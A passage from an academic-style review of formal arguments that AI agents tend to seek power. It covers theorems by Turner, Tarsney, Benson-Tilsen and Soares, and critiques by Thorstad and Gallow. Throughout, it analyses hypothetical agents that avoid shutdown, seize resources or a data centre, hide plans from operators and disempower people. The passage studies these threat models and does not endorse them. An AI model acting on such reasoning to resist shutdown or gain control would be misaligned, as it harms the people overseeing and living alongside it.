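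Even in the model, the optimal action isn't always the one that gives the agent more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because they measure power as an average over goals, and a few goals with a lot to gain can raise that average. Suppose a move is better by 20 points for one goal in ten and worse by 1 point for the other nine. The average gain is 1.1 points, even though the move is worse for most goals. Turner and colleagues can rule out such cases when the agent faces an irreversible choice and one option leads to a copy of the other's long-run outcomes, plus more.

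The proofs cover only what the modeller has included. They assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite, and that planning takes no time or energy. Other agents appear only as part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. If people would respond to a grab for power by cutting off the electricity, an optimal policy will account for that only if the modeller has included it in the transition probabilities.

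### A model with resources

Five years before Turner and colleagues presented their theorems at a conference, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) took a different approach. Its model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a stock of resources to share out among them. The resources determine which actions the agent can take in each region, and some of those actions produce more resources. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total.

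Their proofs are about what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that returns everything it borrows and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels uses energy, for example, but later produces more than it used. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The agent may still do so if it cares about the region. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the region's state can matter to it, $u$ the best it can do elsewhere without extra resources, and $u'$ what it can do elsewhere with them. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

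$$u'>u+\Delta$$

This result doesn't depend on reshuffling. It holds for each particular goal that meets the conditions, and it is about resources, which do not appear in Turner and colleagues' theorems. But the conditions assume away most of what separates a local advantage from an all-things-considered benefit. A "cheap lunch" by definition returns at least the resources it uses. Surplus resources never do harm in this model, so there is no upkeep. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so people in a region the agent has stripped can't retaliate against its factories elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious.

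They illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but 1s in some regions matter more to it than 1s in others. Suppose people live in a region marked 0110, which the agent doesn't care about, and a region it does care about is marked 0000. The agent will burn the people's four cells and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it does care about the people's region, it will still burn the cells there or set them to 1, leaving at most a single 0, so people who liked 0110 lose it in either case.

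Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks the results about indifferent agents are plausible but not news. He gives the example of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds to powder every morning. He adds that the agent's designers would presumably choose how much weight it gives to each region. If they gave the people's region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. This is a good reply to the worry about burning, but it doesn't stop the agent from rearranging the region. A large weight would make the agent work harder to turn 0110 into 1111. The designers would have to get both the agent's goals for people and the weight it gives them right.

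Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an indifferent agent would leave people alone only if the resources where people live were worth less than it takes to get them. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Greater resources in the asteroid belt wouldn't help, because the agent could take both. Like Bostrom, they expect such an agent to cooperate with people only while it gains more by cooperating than by using force. They are right to compare whole plans, but they give figures only for how much energy there is on Earth, not for how hard it would be to take it from people who object.

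### Agents that make mistakes

No real system plans perfectly in a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the result to a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. The extended result depends on whether the decision-making procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

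The six cases in the table show why optimality isn't essential. Suppose a clumsy agent picks its end state at random, but each extra point of reward makes a state twice as likely to be picked. It shuts down 57% of the time when shutdown has a reward of 3, 29% when it has 2, and 14% when it has 1. The agent is therefore more likely to go on than to shut down in four of the six cases, the same four in which an optimal agent goes on. Even an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible shuts down in only two cases, when shutdown has a reward of 1. The result doesn't apply to an agent that always shuts down whatever the rewards, because that agent isn't retargetable.

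*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022), the doctoral dissertation that collects this work, adds that the more power there is to gain, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking. Tarsney defines power differently but also finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Turner predicted in his dissertation, on the basis of the theorems, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to "take over the world". He later became much more critical of the first paper and came to think that optimal policies are a misleading guide to trained systems, because reward shapes a system during training and needn't become the system's goal. He still considers the theorems informative about agents that do choose actions for the sake of their outcomes, and he thinks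 the sequel is more likely to apply to realistic agents. A further question is whether reshuffled reward functions tell us much about the goals of real agents.

### Avoiding shutdown and seizing power

Thorstad objects that even if the theorems apply to real agents, they support the wrong premise. He calls this "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe depends on the catastrophic pursuit claim, but Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. If an AI system already wants to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why they can't simply switch it off, but not why it would want to disempower them.

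Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they present this as an extrapolation, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. Their definition of power doesn't show that seeking power harms others either, because it covers any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in this sense to save the whales. An agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, because shutdown is the state with the most power if we average only over a reward function that rewards shutdown and nothing else.

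A defender can answer part of this. An agent that stops its operators from switching it off already has some control over them, and it may need a great deal more to prevent every future attempt. How much it needs depends on what else would keep it running, since an agent might also survive by making itself too useful to switch off.

The defender can also put a takeover into the model directly. Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward faces a one-time choice. If it leaves people in charge, it can settle in any of ten end states. If it takes over, it can settle in any of a hundred others. When the rewards are all different, taking over is best in 100 out of every 110 ways of reassigning them among the end states, or about 91%. The mathematics isn't limited to shutdown, so premise shifting isn't a flaw in the theorems themselves.

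But the 91% comes entirely from the numbers ten and a hundred, which the theorems don't supply. Thorstad borrows Gallow's point that disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. This doesn't refute the defender, since an agent might lose every option that involves people and gain more of other kinds, but somebody has to show that a takeover would leave the agent with more options overall. The example also assumes that the takeover is certain to succeed.

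### Dreamland

It isn't obvious how to count an agent's options. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorem about moves implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

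In the six-case example, we could replace the shutdown state with ten states that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. There are then twelve end states, and the best one is in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve reshufflings. Shutdown was best in only a third of the original six, although the world outside hasn't changed.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, the danger is easy to avoid, because developers can build a Dreamland and tell their systems about it. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting nine sheep and counting ten, and would treat Dreamland much like shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that the number of states in a region poorly predicts whether an agent will go there. We then can't infer that agents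 will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

One could reply that Dreamland would have to run on some computer. An agent that stayed outside could build many more computers and count the same sheep on them, so the outside world would contain a copy of Dreamland and much more. The theorem would then favour staying out. This rules out a small Dreamland on one server if we divide both regions into states equally finely. But the theorem doesn't specify how finely to divide them, and a modeller who lists every flock of sheep separately and lumps the outside world into two states will get the opposite result.

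The defender would do better to accept that an agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, but add that it would not regard all outcomes in the outside world that way. This is plausible for many of the goals developers might give a system. A translation program's goal would depend on which contracts it translates, not on how many sheep it counts. For an agent like that, Dreamland is worth no more than a single shutdown state, and going on is again best in four cases out of six. This saves the result about shutdown, but only by assuming something about what agents will want, which counting reshuffled rewards was meant to avoid.

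## The view that more power attracts most agents but ranks few real choices

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that collect rewards in every state they pass through, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove theirs for a world of regions linked only by resources. Tarsney looks for a result that needs neither assumption. He asks which final outcomes an agent in a given situation could bring about, and how likely it could make each one. The wider that range, the more power the situation gives the agent. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he also proves that in many choices we can't say which option agents will tend to prefer until we know something about what they want.

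### What an agent can bring about

Tarsney represents a choice as a decision tree. At each fork, either the agent chooses the branch or chance determines it with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each fork where it has a choice. Each strategy produces a lottery, a probability distribution over the final outcomes.

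Suppose a town owns an empty plot that will become a park, a library or a car park, and an AI agent can influence the decision. If the agent supports the park, the town builds it with probability 0.7 and otherwise builds a car park. If the agent supports the library, the town builds that with probability 0.6 and otherwise builds a car park. The agent can toss a fair coin to decide which to support, which gives the park a probability of 0.35, the library 0.3 and the car park 0.35. With biased coins it can get every other mixture of the two plans. Tarsney measures the agent's power by this set of available lotteries.

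The value of a situation $t$ to an agent is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ that it offers:

$$u(t)=\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}(t)}\ \sum_{o} l(o)\,u(o)$$

At a fork, the agent takes the branch that leads to the situation with the highest value. This comparison is all-things-considered because it covers everything that could happen further down each branch. But as in Turner and colleagues' model, a drawback counts only if the modeller has included it in the tree.

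### Goals drawn at random

To say what agents will choose when we don't know their goals, Tarsney imagines drawing a utility function at random from some probability distribution. It gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and there are at least three outcomes. He places three conditions on the distribution:

- It is symmetric. Utilities of 0.9 for the park, 0.4 for the library and 0.1 for the car park are exactly as likely as the same three numbers in any other order.
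- It is regular. No region of possible utility functions, however small, has probability zero if it has any volume.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that the agent likes all outcomes equally is zero, because a system like that would have no goals to speak of.

Turner and colleagues' reshuffled rewards express the same idea as the symmetry condition. Tarsney deliberately adds no further assumptions, such as that all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely or that an agent's liking for parks is independent of its liking for libraries, because ignorance of an agent's goals gives us no reason to believe either.

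A "random agent" has a utility function drawn in this way, maximises expected utility, and picks at random when two options are equally good. Tarsney defines three grades of instrumental convergence. A ranking of situations by power is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two situations is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each grade requires this to be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions, including distributions in which nearly every agent strongly likes one outcome and strongly dislikes the rest.

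Tarsney considers four ways of ranking situations by power.

| Ranking | What the more powerful situation offers | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in all directions | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and at least one more | Weak |
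| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to spare in all directions | Strict |

### More of everything

Suppose situation A offers every lottery that situation B does, and more. An agent can get any lottery in A that it would choose in B, so A is never worse for it. To show that some agents strictly prefer A, Tarsney takes a lottery $l$ that only A offers. Since agents can mix their strategies, the lotteries in B form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, and $l$ lies outside it. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat boundary can separate a point from such a shape, and any such boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks $l$ above everything in B. Small changes to the utilities don't change this ranking, so a region of utility functions favours A, and regularity gives that region positive probability.

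If $q$ is the total probability that an agent strictly prefers A, the remaining agents are indifferent and toss a coin. The probability of choosing A is therefore

$$q+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+q)$$

which is more than a half.

In B, for instance, the agent might be able to guarantee either the park or the library, while in A it could guarantee the car park as well. If it never likes two outcomes equally, then by symmetry it likes the car park best with probability 1/3. Otherwise A and B are equally good for it and it picks between them at random, so overall it chooses A with probability 2/3. But half of the agents that choose A do so at random, and they would choose B if A had the slightest drawback.

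Interiority removes these ties. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of the park, the library and the car park. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, we can move a lottery only within the triangle's plane. A lottery is in the interior of a set if we could move it a small distance in any direction in that plane without leaving the set. A lottery that gives the car park no chance lies on an edge of the triangle, so it can't be in the interior of any set of lotteries.

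Imagine that with a small budget the agent can raise any one outcome's probability to 0.5 and leave the others at 0.25 each. With a large budget it can raise any one to 0.8 and leave the others at 0.1. The large budget's lotteries surround the small budget's on all sides. Now take whichever lottery an agent likes best under the small budget. Since it doesn't like all outcomes equally, it likes some outcome $x$ better than some outcome $y$. If we move a little probability $\varepsilon$ from $y$ to $x$, the result is still available under the large budget, and expected utility rises by

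$$\varepsilon\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)>0$$

Every agent with any preferences therefore does better with the large budget, and would accept a small enough drawback to get it. An agent with utilities of 1 for the park, 0.5 for the library and 0 for the car park gets 0.85 from the large budget and 0.625 from the small one.

Neither proof relies much on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Inclusion guarantees that no agent does worse, and interiority guarantees that every agent with preferences does better, whatever those preferences are. Someone who rejects the assumption can therefore still accept most of what Tarsney shows here.

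Tarsney thinks these two rankings cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. An agent that survives can still do nothing, but it can also do other things. Survival therefore ranks above destruction by inclusion, and in most cases by interiority too. This assumes that an idle agent has the same effect on the world as a destroyed one, which isn't quite right if its operators stay on guard while it is running.

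The argument about information is similar. Suppose the agent can send the town one of two letters. The first leads to the park if one councillor is in charge, the second leads to the park if her rival is in charge, and the wrong letter leads to a car park. If the two councillors are equally likely to be in charge, either letter gives the park a probability of 1/2. An agent that finds out who is in charge can guarantee the park, or the car park if it wants that instead. Since the agent can also ignore what it has learned, free information never removes a lottery from the set it can choose from, as long as nobody treats the agent differently for having the information.

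Resources are a less certain case. An agent with more money or computing power would rank higher by interiority if those resources made it better at bringing about anything whatsoever. Tarsney says this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization". For example, money doesn't help an agent that wants to have been poor.

Results this simple may only restate the definition of power, an objection Gallow has made to similar definitions, but they at least help identify the conditions under which the value claim and the pursuit claim go together. If one situation includes another, an agent gives up nothing by moving from the smaller to the larger, so a local advantage is also an all-things-considered benefit.

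Real choices are rarely like that. If the translation program waits for its processors, it gains the option of an excellent late translation but loses the option of a decent early one, so neither situation includes the other. Tarsney accepts that almost every choice involves such trade-offs, and that inclusion and interiority will "rarely if ever" rank a real agent's options. He compares results about inclusion and interiority to results about infinitely repeated games, which nobody plays but which still help us understand long finite games.

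### Different kinds of influence

Someone who can choose between a library and a car park seems to have more power than someone who can only get a public park, although neither can get what the other can. Tarsney captures this with permuted inclusion, which lets us relabel the outcomes before we compare two situations. If we swap "public park" and "library", the second person's single lottery becomes one of the first person's, and the first person has others too. Permuted inclusion closely resembles the relation in Turner and colleagues' theorems, where one region of states contains a copy of another, but Tarsney relabels final outcomes instead of states along the way.

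Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent because of symmetry. A random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, and adding more lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But the additions may not make the agent any more likely to prefer the copy. Tarsney gives an example in which the agent can stay where it is, with one lottery, or move to a situation with a choice of two.

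| | Park | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Move and take the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Move and take the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the park and the library turns the lottery from staying into the first lottery from moving. Moving also offers a second lottery, so it gives the agent more power. The car park has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the park or the library. An agent that prefers the park stays, and one that prefers the library moves and takes the second lottery. These preferences are equally likely, so a random agent moves half the time. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have moved without it.

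Permuted interiority rules this out by requiring the stronger situation to extend a little beyond the relabelled copy in every direction. Some agents are almost indifferent between the weaker situation's lotteries and the copy, but slightly prefer the weaker situation. Because the stronger situation offers a little more than the copy, these agents prefer it to the weaker one. So do all the agents that prefer the copy. Symmetry guarantees an even split between the weaker situation and the copy, so the additional agents tip the balance towards the stronger situation and make the ranking strictly convergent.

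Preferring the stronger situation isn't absolutely convergent, because some agents still prefer the weaker one. Suppose the stronger situation gives the park a probability of at least 0.6 and the library and the car park at least 0.1 each, and lets the agent distribute the remaining 0.2 as it likes. In the weaker situation, the agent has no influence, and the probabilities are 1/6 for the park, 1/6 for the library and 2/3 for the car park. If we swap the park's and the car park's probabilities in the weaker situation, the resulting lottery is in the middle of the set available in the stronger one. But an agent that cares only about getting a car park will choose the weaker situation, where its chance is 2/3, because its chance in the stronger one is at most 0.3.

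How often a random agent chooses the stronger situation here depends on the distribution of goals, and Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent chooses it about 56% of the time. Without the freedom to distribute the last 0.2, that figure would be exactly 50%. So "more likely than not" can be a very small effect, even when one agent can influence the result and another can't.

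Unlike the proofs for plain inclusion and interiority, these two need symmetric goals. They also depend on how we list the outcomes, so Thorstad's objection about Dreamland applies to them too. Plain inclusion avoids the objection because Dreamland offers none of the outside outcomes, but for the same reason it can't rank Dreamland against the outside world.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

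Many pairs of situations remain unranked even if we allow relabelling. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. This rules out a more useful measure, a single number for the power each situation gives an agent, where random agents tend to choose the situation with the higher number.

His proof works for any number of outcomes, but three are enough. Suppose the agent must choose between a veto and a campaign. The veto lets it rule out one use of the plot, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The campaign lets it raise the probability of any one use to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

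| The agent's utilities | Best result with the veto | Best result with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1 only wants to avoid one bad outcome, which the veto guarantees. The campaign is better for an agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0, because it gives the best possible chance of that agent's one good outcome. For agents between these extremes, the veto is the right choice if the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best.

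Suppose almost all agents are easy to please, and each outcome is equally likely to be disliked. This distribution can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions if it gives every other kind of goal a little probability. Almost every random agent then takes the veto. If almost all agents are hard to please, almost every one takes the campaign. A complete ranking must place one of these options at least as high as the other, so it would fail for one of the two distributions.

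A measure that Tarsney offers as an example shows how this happens. It takes the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes, such as "park or library", and averages these over all the sets. The veto scores about 0.69 and the campaign 0.65. This is a reasonable way to measure influence, but it is useless for predicting what hard-to-please agents will do.

How an agent's values are spread across outcomes also matters. An agent that finds most outcomes about equally good, apart from a few extreme ones, will want influence over those few. An agent that finds half of all outcomes good and half bad will want to secure a good one, but won't much mind which.

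We could avoid the impossibility result by assuming more about agents' goals. If we again draw the utilities independently and evenly, two thirds of random agents take the veto. But this prediction depends partly on how we assume utilities are spread, and an actual training process might produce mostly agents that are hard to please. So in choices like this one, we can't predict what an agent will do from instrumental convergence alone.

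### Absolute power

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is better for an agent than either a veto or a campaign. An agent with absolute power over the plot can choose any lottery in the triangle, so by inclusion its situation ranks above every situation with a smaller set. An easy-to-please agent can avoid the outcome it dislikes, and a hard-to-please agent can guarantee the one it wants. The ranking doesn't depend on which kind of agent it is, because no agent has to give up protection against bad outcomes to get a better chance of good ones.

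Not every agent strictly prefers absolute power to the veto. The easy-to-please agent gets 1 from the veto, which is the most it can get. The veto's best lotteries lie on the edge of the triangle. The campaign's lotteries all lie in the interior, so every agent that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes strictly prefers absolute power to the campaign.

No real agent could bring about every outcome with complete certainty, so Tarsney's argument has to work for near-absolute power too. He points out that expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change. Suppose the agent can give any outcome a probability of 0.99 and must leave 0.005 for each of the others. This now ranks above the campaign by interiority but doesn't include the veto, because the agent can't rule anything out completely. The easy-to-please agent gets 0.995 from it and should keep its veto. But for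 an agent with utilities of 1, $x$ and 0, near-absolute power is better than the veto whenever

$$0.99+0.005x>\tfrac{1}{2}(1+x)$$

that is, whenever $x$ is less than about 0.99. With independently and evenly drawn utilities, 99% of random agents would accept it. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are already excellent, and Tarsney allows for these. He says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they can expect very desirable results without it or getting it is very costly.

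His result therefore predicts most about the agents that Bostrom and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, which could realistically hope to control nearly everything. It predicts much less about AI agents that live among many others of similar strength, as people do now, because none of them can get near absolute power. Such an agent can gain influence over some things by giving up others, such as a quiet private life, and at serious risk. Its options will be more like the veto and the campaign, and we will need to know its goals to say which it prefers.

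What even a very capable agent can guarantee depends on what we count as an outcome. If "a park" is one outcome, an agent that controls the council can guarantee it. If we distinguish a park that the townspeople freely chose from a park that the agent imposed, controlling the council makes the first impossible. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible in principle if we divide outcomes finely enough. For an agent that cares about such distinctions, complete control would rule out some of the outcomes it might want most.

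### Whether one agent's power reduces another's

Nothing so far implies that people would lose power if an AI agent gained it. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* treats this as a separate question. It mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would then be disempowered. Tarsney leaves the question open, but gives an example in which everyone can have absolute power at once. A group of friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the order because each can get any pizza with certainty.

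This works because the friends defer to one another. If you insist on mushrooms and I insist on anchovies, I have the power to get what I want only if you lack the power to stop me. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent take it from others.

There is a proof for the extreme case, in which players' interests are completely opposed. It comes from midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post by Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner under their forum names. They define a player's power as the best result it could get on average, over a range of goals it might have, if everyone else carried on playing as they do now. In a constant-sum game the players' rewards always add up to the same total $c$. Since the best result a player could get is at least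 as good as the result it does get, the powers of all the players must add up to at least $c$:

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i\ \geq\ c$$

They add up to exactly $c$ only if every player is already making its best response to the others.

Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they don't. If both always show heads, the first can win every time by carrying on, and the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, although there is only one point to win. If both play at random, neither can average more than 1/2 a point, so their total power falls to 1. Better play removes the excess power, and after that one player can gain power only if the other loses some.

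The commenter Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, oddly, this definition gives players more total power the worse they play. Turner replied that intuitions about power are wrong here. The oddity arises because the definition holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. The second player would lose the power to win every time as soon as the first noticed the switch to tails, so an agent's power on this definition may be much greater than the power it could keep once others react. Tarsney can include such reactions in his trees, as he does with the friends who go along with any suggestion.

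Most situations fall somewhere between complete competition and the harmony of the pizza order. midco and TurnTrout conjecture that power becomes scarcer as players' goals diverge, but they prove only the constant-sum case. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, adds a partial result that power isn't scarce when players share all their payoffs. Related work instead measures empowerment, which is roughly how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens to it next. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes what happens when several agents each try to maximise their own empowerment. In some environments one agent can gain only at another's expense, in others they all end up with a lot, and in some they settle into a more complicated balance.

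An agent's objective can matter as much as its environment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in small grids of walls and movable boxes, while a bystander pursued its own goals. They checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. In one set of 100 layouts, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant trained to work out the user's goal and help with it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of the layouts. An assistant with the same abilities, trained instead to increase the user's empowerment, did so in only 27% of the same layouts.

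Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant in the first case froze the bystander to stop its movements, which the assistant treated as interference. In a layout from another set, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. Training an assistant to increase both people's empowerment often helped the bystander, but the user then did worse. The bystanders in these simulations never learned to avoid or resist the assistant, and the assistants were increasing someone else's control, not their own. So we can't learn from the experiment how an AI agent would compete with people for power, but it does show that an agent can take control away from someone without having any goal that concerns them.

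An AI agent with absolute power over the plot might always build whatever the townspeople asked for. The townspeople could then get any outcome they liked, so on Tarsney's definition they would also have absolute power over the plot, just as each of the friends does over the pizza. If the agent wanted a park regardless of what they thought, they would have no power over the plot. The agent could do the same things in either case, and the townspeople's power would last only as long as the agent was willing to build what they asked for.

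## The view that useful power need not be worth pursuing

An AI agent that wants absolute power over the town's plot first has to get it. It may need to win over the council and hide its plans from its operators, which takes time it could spend on other things. Gallow and Thorstad think that arguments about power-seeking often pass over this stage too quickly. Neither disputes that things like money and technology could help agents with many different goals, but they deny that this shows such agents will seek power or try to take enough of it to displace humanity.

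### Being a billionaire and becoming one

If Gallow were a billionaire, the money might help him achieve his ends. He is still very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Having a billion dollars would give him a local advantage, but trying to get it wouldn't benefit him all things considered.

This is why he separates the value claim from the pursuit claim. He finds the value claim plausible for some of the things on Bostrom's list. But anyone who argues that a superintelligent agent will probably cause a catastrophe needs the pursuit claim, because they are predicting what the agent will do.

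In informal discussions, people often argue that an AI agent "will be incentivised" to get something, such as more computing power, and conclude straight away that it will probably try. The phrase could mean that the agent would be better off if it succeeded or that it would be rational to try, and Gallow thinks it hides the difference. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, because when challenged, people defend the easy claim that computing power would be useful, but the rest of the time they rely on the harder claim that the agent would be rational to pursue it.

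The charge hardly applies to Carlsmith, who treats the step from incentives to actual power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be wrong. It applies more to Bostrom's use of "implying". Others reply to Gallow that a superintelligence could get power so easily that power would be worth pursuing in nearly every case where it was useful. Gallow disputes this, but his formal results don't depend on who is right, because they directly test whether power would be worth pursuing.

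### Choosing between two acts

Gallow grants his opponents that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible desires unless somebody designs them carefully. He thinks people could reasonably question both assumptions. He then asks which acts such an agent would choose.

His standard for convergence is low. An act counts as convergent if an agent choosing among $n$ acts has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. With ten acts, an 11% chance is enough. He concludes that most of the items on Bostrom's list don't meet even this standard in general.

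Individual exceptions to instrumental convergence are easy to find. An agent whose only goal is to die has no reason to protect itself. Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button changes its desires back. This agent serves its present goal best by letting its goal change repeatedly.

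Gallow proves that such exceptions always exist. Whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, an agent will favour the first act if it values only a set of outcomes which that act makes more likely. He treats this proof as a warm-up, because Bostrom claims only that most agents would seek these things, and infinitely many exceptions could still be a tiny share of all possible desires.

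To measure the share, Gallow lists all the ways the world could turn out and lets $D(W)$ be how well world $W$ satisfies the agent's desires. The agent gives each world a probability $P_A(W)$ on the supposition that it performs act $A$. The act's expected utility is the average of $D(W)$ weighted by those probabilities.

We don't know $D$, so he places three conditions on our uncertainty about it:

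- We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well, at some average level $\mu$.
- A world is as likely to be better than $\mu$ by any given amount as it is to be worse by that amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

Gallow proves that under these conditions the agent is exactly as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$, whatever the two acts are. This is because each possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which every world that was better than average by some amount is worse than average by the same amount. The two sets rank the acts in opposite orders. So if the pi agent's desires were random and it could either go on calculating or stop to seize a data centre, we should give each act a probability of 50%.

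This isn't a reassuring forecast, because few people would switch on a machine that had an even chance of seizing a data centre. Gallow's result that random desires don't favour seizing it undermines one argument for expecting the worst, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe.

The result also depends on the second condition, that good and bad surprises are equally likely. Suppose each world has a 10% chance of being wonderful for the agent and is otherwise worthless to it. The agent can have one world for certain or toss a coin between two others. The certain world is better about 10% of the time, the coin toss is better about 17% of the time, and otherwise they tie. The coin toss is better more often because either of its two worlds might be wonderful. The agents that people worry about may well be like this, since an agent that wants only paperclips would find nearly every ordinary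 future worthless.

### Why the number of acts matters

With three or more acts, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others, even though every pair is evenly matched. To calculate by how much, Gallow adds the assumption that we draw the value of each world independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. He also assumes that no two acts can lead to exactly the same world, since the world includes the agent's choice. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility, as far as we can tell without knowing the agent's desires, is then

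$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and gets smaller as the act's probabilities are spread over more worlds, because the good and bad values of those worlds tend to cancel out when averaged. An act with a certain outcome can be far better or far worse than average, and usually only an act well above average beats all its rivals.

| Act | Square root | Chance that it is the best of the three |
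|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 38% |
| An even gamble between two outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages for three bell curves of different widths. The agent is therefore somewhat biased towards acts that "leave less up to chance". By symmetry, the certain act is also the most likely of the three to be the worst.

He also proves that in a choice between $n$ acts, each of them has at least a

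$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

chance of being chosen. That is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four, and about 0.2% with ten. To be the best, an act has to beat $n-1$ rivals. It has an even chance against each, and if it beats some of them, it is at least as likely as before to beat the rest. So we can't completely rule out any act, including a takeover. There is a ceiling too. Since an act has only an even chance of beating any one rival, it can never have more than an even chance of beating them all.

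Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that a preference for leaving less to chance would favour getting rid of people, even though people are unpredictable. First, a future without them might not be more predictable. Second, even if it were, the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they responded, which would be hard to predict.

The same preference for leaving less to chance may count against some of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent doesn't yet know what its more intelligent self will decide to do, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance. New technology can also have unpredictable results. If the agent is very disruptive, even its own survival might make the future less predictable than its death would.

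Gallow adds that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but they still almost certainly won't pick 500,000,000. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to dancing the Macarena, and very unlikely to do either.

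### Keeping options and keeping desires

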